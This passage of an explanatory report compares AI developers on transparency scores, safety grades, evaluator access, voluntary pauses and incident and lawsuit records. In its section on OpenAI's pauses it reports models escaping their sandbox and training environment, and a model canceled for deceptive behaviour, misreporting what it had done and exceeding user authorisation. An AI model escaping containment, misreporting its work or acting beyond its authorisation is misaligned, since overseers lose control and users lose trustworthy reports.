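| Amazon | Other | Businesses | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Dedicated lab | Consumers or mixed | Closed | Company | 35 |
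| DeepSeek | Dedicated lab | Consumers or mixed | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Ad-funded platform | Consumers or mixed | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Other | Consumers or mixed | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Dedicated lab | Consumers or mixed | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| xAI | Dedicated lab | Consumers or mixed | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| Midjourney | Dedicated lab | Consumers or mixed | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

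The mean score is about 41. The two ad-funded platforms average 36 and the seven dedicated labs average 32, so organization type explains little of the variation. If Writer, which makes AI software for businesses, counted as a dedicated lab, the labs would average 37, above the platforms.

The companies disclosed least about training data, compute, how people use their models and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 published none of the information researchers looked for on energy, carbon emissions or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Competition might explain this omission, because a rival could estimate a model's training compute from the energy used. Safety can't explain much of it. Lawsuits are a plausible reason for secrecy about training data, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

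Companies were more willing to publish test results, but they often left out the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without this information a high score is hard to interpret, because a model may score well on questions it has already seen.

### Do business customers make companies more open?

The type of customer predicts the scores better than the type of organization. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, while the other nine average about 29. Only three of the 715 possible groups of four companies average at least 68, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers also divided the 13 companies by region, release method and several other traits, and trying many divisions makes it more likely that at least one will show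 a large gap by chance.

A bank or hospital that buys a model may have to explain to its own regulator how the model works and where its data came from. IBM also promises to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Granite models, so it has good reason to know what went into them. Consumers rarely ask for such things. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the gap between companies that sell to businesses and the rest is widest for data, compute and other resources, where the business sellers earned around five times as many points.

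Amazon doesn't fit this explanation well. It sells to businesses but scored 39, below Anthropic and Google and 56 points below IBM. The other three business sellers average 78, so knowing that a company sells to businesses doesn't narrow down its score much. The customer categories are also debatable. Anthropic already earned most of its money from businesses in 2025, and Mistral sells largely to businesses and governments. Moving both into the business group would lower that group's average to 56, compared with 28 for the remaining seven companies.

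IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may instead have scored high because they don't make frontier models, so their competitors would learn little from their methods. Amazon also sells to businesses, but its Nova models were meant to compete with the leading ones, and its score resembles those of other large developers. The three high scorers have both business customers and less valuable secrets, so it is hard to separate the two influences. Being behind the frontier isn't enough by itself to produce a high score, since Mistral was somewhat behind the leaders and scored only 18.

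### Open weights and secret training

Companies that published the weights of the model under review average 50, compared with 35 for companies that kept them private. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three that published weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30.

A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing the documents the model learned from, the people who labeled its data or the dangers found in testing. IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one to let a third party, such as an auditor, see it. Meta published Llama 4's weights without a technical report. Meta and the chip makers give models away to win developers, and they get most of that benefit from the weights alone.

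Some nonprofits and universities disclose more. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo language models since 2024. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center did much the same with a model called Apertus. Wan and colleagues excluded universities and nonprofits, so their ranking can't show whether these groups disclose the most. These examples suggest they might, although neither group's models were near the frontier.

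### How much did disclosure fall?

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones on data, use and monitoring, so part of the fall is due to a harder test. The mix of companies also changed, with four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaging about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49, and two of them, IBM and Writer, improved.

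Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of changes to the test. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained it had broken a public commitment. A stricter test also explains changes in rank less easily, though new indicators may suit some companies better than others. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

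How the researchers collected information also affects the comparison. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the six that did not average 25. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists all four business sellers among the seven. Within that group, the business sellers average 68 and Google, OpenAI and Meta average 36, so the customer gap shrinks from 39 points to 32. This adjustment is too severe in one way, because filling in a long questionnaire is itself a choice to disclose. It is also based on only seven companies.

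Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part, so the ranking includes no hardware vendor. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. If the most secretive companies are the most likely to refuse, the true average is lower than 41.

A high score also means only that a company published a lot. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much from reporting its water use as from stating how much risk would make it stop a release. The scores describe models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and no newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

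### Company choice or incentives?

The researchers conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on incentives that affect the whole industry. The wide spread of scores supports this conclusion, as do some changes over time. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025 while it sold to the same kind of customer, and Meta's score fell while advertising supplied nearly all of its revenue. Neither company's main source of money changed, so it can't explain the change in score.

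But companies also respond to incentives that an outsider may not notice. Roughly half of the points AI21 Labs earned in 2024 came from information it first published in its report to the researchers, so the ranking itself may have given it a reason to disclose more. A high ranking is useful advertising for a small company that wants business customers.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. Two of the five are dedicated labs, two are ad-funded platforms, and Amazon earns its money from shopping and cloud computing. Their similar position in the market seems to have mattered more than their different sources of money.

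Laws could change these incentives for all these organizations at once. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to publish some information about risks. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, though companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

### Letting outsiders in

A developer can also show its secrets to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and Sam Altman responded by promising outside researchers "employee level" access at OpenAI. Both companies signed an accord at the White House in which developers pledged to work with external evaluators.

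Anthropic was the first to open its offices to outside evaluators. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, as Boero also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

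A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ between assessors:

| Assessor and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
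| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
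| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations | OpenAI's general terms; findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's program appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

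The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. Transluce will examine at least one unreleased model but can't publish what it finds. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can halt a release, will get the full, unredacted findings.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, on what it can publish from conversations with employees, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards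 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such rights as an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of assessors, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge and thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI.

METR has similar rights at Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it can say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. These rights prevent a company from concealing that it withheld material, but readers still can't check the finding themselves.

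In November 2026 METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with important evidence redacted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for keeping the details from the public did not justify keeping them from a committee that would treat them as confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

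Anthropic's reason combines safety and competition, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4. If faster AI progress is dangerous, then helping competitors is too, and a company that believes this can present almost any trade secret as a safety measure. Byrne's proposal would help separate the two motives, since confidential disclosure to a few lawmakers would give competitors much less than publication would, though the information could still leak.

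Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside evaluators can replace public evidence. An accountant can audit a company because accounting has agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgment, and other researchers can't improve the methods. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious actors, and that evaluators can publish their reasoning even if they can't publish all the evidence behind it. The disagreement depends partly on how much can safely be published. Descriptions of test methods and their failures are easier to publish than details of how to train a stronger model.

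Anthropic and OpenAI are both dedicated labs, so organization type can't explain why their terms differ. A company may also treat some outsiders differently from others. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A month later, it gave METR employee-like access.

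## Does organization type predict safety practice?

A company can publish a great deal about a model it tested carelessly, so openness is only part of the evidence on safety. The rest includes which tests the company runs, who can stop a release, what happens to employees who complain, and whether the company ever gives up money to be careful. Two nonprofits have graded AI developers on their safety practices in enough detail to compare types of organization. In 2026 a few developers also decided whether to be cautious when caution would cost them money, and those decisions are harder to fake than a written policy.

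### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The broader set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and brings out an edition about twice a year. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas:

| Area | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release |
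| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; privacy; response to incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Danger thresholds and planned safeguards |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behavior; positions on regulation |

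Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area, from F (worth 0) to A+ (worth 4.3), though not every reviewer graded every area. They could weight the indicators within an area however they chose. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. An indicator therefore tends to count for more in an area with fewer indicators. On average, each of the four indicators on existential safety is worth about 4% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing is worth less than 2%.

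Five of the reviewers are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, David Krueger at the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal, Sharon Li at Wisconsin–Madison and Yi Zeng at Renmin University in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance program at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The Future of Life Institute is open about its concern over AI risk. In 2023 it organized an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it describes the index as a way to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries. Their views would distort a comparison between organization types only if they lowered some companies' grades more than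 others'. That may have happened to Mistral, whose leaders have often played down catastrophic risk.

| Company | Type | Headquarters | Answered the institute's survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dedicated lab | United States | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Dedicated lab | United States | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Ad-funded platform | United States (parent) | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ad-funded platform | United States | Yes | 1.32 |
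| Z.ai | Dedicated lab | China | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Other | China | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Dedicated lab | United States | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Dedicated lab | China | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Dedicated lab | France | No | 0.33 |

xAI counts as a dedicated lab here because it developed most of its practices before SpaceX bought it.

### How much does type explain?

The six dedicated labs average 1.21 and the two ad-funded platforms 1.67, while Alibaba is alone in its group with 0.87. To see how much of the variation between companies these groups account for, calculate

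share explained = Σ_g n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ_i (s_i − m)²,

where s_i is the score of company i, m is the average of all nine scores, n_g is the number of companies in group g, and m_g is that group's average. The share is 100% if all the companies within each group have the same score, and zero if all the groups have the same average.

The overall average is 1.27, and the squared distances from it add up to 5.72. For organization type, the top of the fraction is

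6 × (1.21 − 1.27)² + 2 × (1.67 − 1.27)² + (0.87 − 1.27)² ≈ 0.49,

so type accounts for about 9% of the variance. For headquarters country, the five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese ones 0.74, and Mistral has 0.33. The top of the fraction is then 3.05, or about 53% of the variance.

Neither percentage estimates how much type or country matters among AI companies in general, because even meaningless labels explain some of the variance in a group this small. Dividing nine companies into three groups at random would account for 25% of the variance on average. Type accounted for less than that and country for more. But 37 of the 504 ways to divide nine companies into groups of five, three and one account for at least as much as country does, so a random division into groups of those sizes would at least match it about one time in 14.

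Groups with one member make the problem worse, because the average of a single score always fits it perfectly. Mistral alone supplies 0.89 of the 3.05 for country, and the index has no other French company to compare it with. The labels are also debatable. Type's share falls to 3% if Google DeepMind counts as a dedicated lab and rises to 15% if xAI joins Alibaba under "other". The index includes no hardware vendors or academic groups.

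Regardless of the arithmetic, the highest and lowest scores both belong to dedicated labs, so knowing that a company is a dedicated lab is almost no help in predicting its rank.

Country's apparent advantage as a predictor has other possible explanations. The four companies outside the United States are all known for publishing their models' weights, and Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, because the businesses that use them choose their own safeguards. At least one indicator supports this complaint, since it measures whether a company prevents others from removing its safeguards through further training, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But the lack of such protection is dangerous, so the penalty may be deserved.

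Whether a company answered the survey accounts for 61% of the variance in scores, more than country does, and the five companies that answered have the five highest scores. Taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators, and answers about whistleblowing or internal testing give reviewers more to credit. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, but their scores were almost the same, so answering didn't guarantee a much better grade.

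### Twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, examined the companies' safety frameworks more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

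Grouped by type, the scores are:

| Type in 2025 | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated lab | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Cohere 8% | 20.4% |
| Ad-funded platform | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% | 20.5% |
| Hardware vendor | Nvidia 16% | 16% |
| Other | G42 24%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, Naver 10% | 17.5% |

Labs and platforms have nearly the same average. Organization type accounts for about 4% of the variance in these scores, less than the 27% that random groups of the same sizes would account for. Naver, a South Korean search and shopping company, could count as an ad-funded platform, which would lower the platforms' average to 17%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

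Country also explains less of the variation in SaferAI's scores than in the institute's index. The nine American companies average 20.8%, and the other three, from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Canada, scored 24%, 10% and 8%. Grouping the companies by country accounts for about 35% of the variance, slightly more than the 27% expected by chance. However, SaferAI could assess only companies that had published a framework. That excluded Z.ai and Mistral, which had promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not delivered it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had made no such promise. The national difference in the institute's index therefore largely reflects which companies had published a policy.

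Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both studies, but the studies are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. The studies disagree about Google DeepMind, which scored well above Meta in the Institute's index and slightly below it in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Google DeepMind gets more credit when reviewers also consider research and testing.

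### Written policies and actual conduct

Both studies rely heavily on documents. SaferAI's team judged only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is strict enough or whether the company keeps it. A developer would therefore score well for a good policy that everyone ignores, and badly for a short policy even if its habits were good. The institute also used news reports and benchmark results, but it could not verify what companies told it and concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture.

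xAI shows how far a policy and conduct can diverge. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Grok 4 model that it released in July 2025 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI had also promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually report them.

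How a company treats whistleblowers reveals more about its safety culture, because employees who see a danger need to believe they can safely report it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. The reviewers thought the policy Meta described to the institute was reasonable, but they lowered Meta's grade because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba fell short of their policies. The gap between policy and conduct therefore appeared at a dedicated lab (OpenAI), both ad-funded platforms (Meta and Google) and a company of neither type (Alibaba).

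Some safeguards were missing at almost every company. For the models in the index, no company had run a controlled experiment to measure how much the model helps people cause serious harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of outside testing compared with internal use, and it said the testing finished after broad internal use had begun. These gaps were similar across companies, so they are more likely to come from pressures or habits common to the industry than from any one source of funding.

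### Promises to pause

Several developers once pledged to pause work if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges. Anthropic's framework used to commit it to pausing even if its competitors did not, but since a revision in February 2026 its decision has depended partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor takes fewer precautions.

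Two of the four companies are dedicated labs and two are ad-funded platforms, so a shared pressure seems a better explanation than organization type. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of slowing AI down.

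There is a serious argument for making a pledge conditional on what other labs do, because one lab's caution achieves little if the others carry on. But if every company waits for the others, none of them will stop. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had weakened frameworks "across the board", because other developers had used its promises as a model.

### OpenAI's pauses and a canceled release

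A delay or cancellation is better evidence of caution than a pledge, unless a careless company would also have found it worthwhile. OpenAI slowed down three times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first slowdown became public on August 18, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. New monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI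 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Another research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI later said it resumed training on October 1.

During that pause OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that the model fell short of its standards, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The main problem was reportedly deceptive behavior (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). The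 Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorized.

OpenAI gave up computing time and a finished product by making these decisions. But the pauses followed security failures that might have brought lawsuits or regulation if OpenAI had carried on as before. The cancellation also made some commercial sense, because businesses don't want an AI agent that lies about the results of its work. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap in its product line was short. A purely commercial company might have made the same choices, though perhaps more slowly.

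### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a response to an emergency. Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision, which Amodei announced less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

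Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both views could be right. Anthropic could lose six weeks of its lead while the field as a whole hardly slows, because its other research continued and its competitors did not stop.

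A smaller-sounding measure may do more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. Lifland estimates that continuing this as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support for Lifland's estimates. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

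*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for such steps on the grounds that they spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that a company's conscience can restrain its commercial interests. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written before Anthropic went public, noted that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the share sale.

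Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day the delay was announced, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A price change over one morning can have many causes. Still, if caution raises a company's value, a delay is weaker evidence that its charter or founders made it put safety before profit.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both dedicated labs, and neither Google nor Meta seems to have announced a similar pause or cancellation in 2026. That is some evidence for dedicated labs. But the other four labs in the index are not known for such decisions either, and a platform may hold a product back without announcing it, as Google did with its early chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, so they had more to be cautious about.

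### What happens to safety when owners change?

Other industries allow better tests because they have many similar workplaces, some of which change owners. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied American nuclear plants. Around 2000, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's roughly 100 commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

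Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (kept after − kept before),

where each term is the average number of safety problems at the plants sold or kept. Suppose problems fall from 10 to 7 a year at the plants that changed hands and from 9 to 8 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale is −3 − (−1) = −2. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups of plants, along with any trend they share. It gives the wrong answer if the groups would have developed differently anyway.

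Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and it improved on some measures, including unplanned shutdowns and fires. One likely reason is that safety and profit required much the same maintenance. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of a shutdown from its customers, while the new owners lost income every day a reactor was shut down. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the sales and the mergers that followed raised reactors' output by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. Federal inspectors also worked at every plant before and after the sale.

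The opposite happened in nursing homes. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied more than 1,600 homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow heavily to buy companies and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The study used the records of millions of patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

Nursing homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. The study instead compared patients by how far they lived from such homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, so living closer to one owned by private equity makes a patient more likely to go there. This approximates random assignment only if distance has no other connection with a patient's health. For patients whose choice depended on distance, going to such a home raised the chance of death during the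 stay or the following 90 days by about 11%, which means about 111 deaths for every 100 that would have occurred at other homes. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

In both studies, one profit-seeking owner mostly replaced another, but the results were opposite. Neglecting a reactor quickly costs its owner money, whereas a nursing home saves money at once by employing fewer nurses, and families may not notice the worse care or be able to move the patient. Medicare also pays for many of the stays, so patients are less able to reward a better home by paying more.

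Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, so a developer can earn more by fixing it. But they can't easily see whether someone could steal a model's weights or whether the model behaves well only during tests. An AI company is therefore more likely to earn money from reliability than from protecting against theft or a rare catastrophe, whether it sells ads, subscriptions or chips.

### Financial strain and public bodies

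Financial pressure may affect safety more than the source of funding does. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared their accident rates with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. All of them earned their money from flying, so organization type can't explain the difference.

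Rose's result is a correlation. Weak finances could lead an airline to cut training or maintenance, but bad management could also cause both losses and accidents. For AI, the result suggests checking whether a developer's safety practices deteriorate when cash is short. The index doesn't clearly support this idea, since Anthropic has the highest score and was running an operating loss by the third quarter of 2026, while Meta is very profitable and scored half as much. A company with losses also may not be short of cash if its investors keep supplying money. A better test would come if the fall in AI shares in late 2026 made funding scarce.

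Removing the profit motive does not remove the pressure either. The American space agency NASA has no shareholders, but its shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew the seals were a risk. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until they treated it as routine instead of as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

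NASA depended on Congress for money and had promised it frequent flights, so a public body can face deadlines as strict as a company's. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure also led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX aircraft, which contributed to two crashes. Vaughan's study covers one organization in depth, so it can't show whether public bodies are safer on average, but it does show how careful people who follow the rules can still drift into danger. The same could happen at an AI lab if a model repeatedly breaks out of its limits in testing and nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that its staff had not yet come to see such escapes as normal.

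AI offers few chances to repeat Hausman's comparison. The closest is SpaceX's purchase of xAI. xAI's grade in the institute's index fell from D in the winter 2025 edition, before the sale, to F in the summer 2026 edition, after it. But DeepSeek, which had not been bought, also fell from D to F, so the simplest comparison shows no effect from the sale. Between the two editions, the institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Elon Musk controlled xAI both before and after the sale.

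Even with more sales to study, researchers would lack data like Hausman's. American nuclear plants must report unplanned shutdowns to a regulator under common rules, and airlines must report accidents. AI developers have no equivalent record of how often their safeguards fail. A new owner could make a lab less safe for years without changing its published framework or its score.

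## Do harms follow the type of organization, or its capability and reach?

Press reports are the closest thing AI has to an accident record. The AI Incident Database, a public archive with human editors, recorded 362 cases in 2025 in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, which uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

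These increases don't show that AI has become more dangerous to use. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, so harm per user could have fallen while the number of incidents rose by 55%. In a survey of businesses that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey, the share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

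Totals for single companies are even harder to interpret, because

recorded incidents = users × harms per user × share of harms that reach the database.

Suppose a famous chatbot has 800 million users and harms one in a million of them each year, and the press covers 30% of the cases. An obscure competitor has 40 million users and harms two in a million, and the press covers 10%. The database will list 240 incidents for the famous chatbot and eight for its competitor, even though the competitor harms users at twice the rate.

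Stanford HAI notes that the database favors English-language media and highly visible cases, so it probably misses many harms from Chinese chatbots. Many incidents also can't be traced to a developer. Two of the three cases that Stanford HAI describes in detail are frauds for which it names no AI developer. One used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and the other used copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website.

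### Lawsuits over chatbots

On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days, five of them from private plaintiffs. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

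OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and that rules should cover the whole industry. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average can include a small group who use it for hours, and the suits are mostly about people like that.

The number of users explains much of OpenAI's legal trouble. According to the suits, OpenAI has nearly half of the American chatbot market. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT wrote, so each court has to decide whether ChatGPT's replies made a difference.

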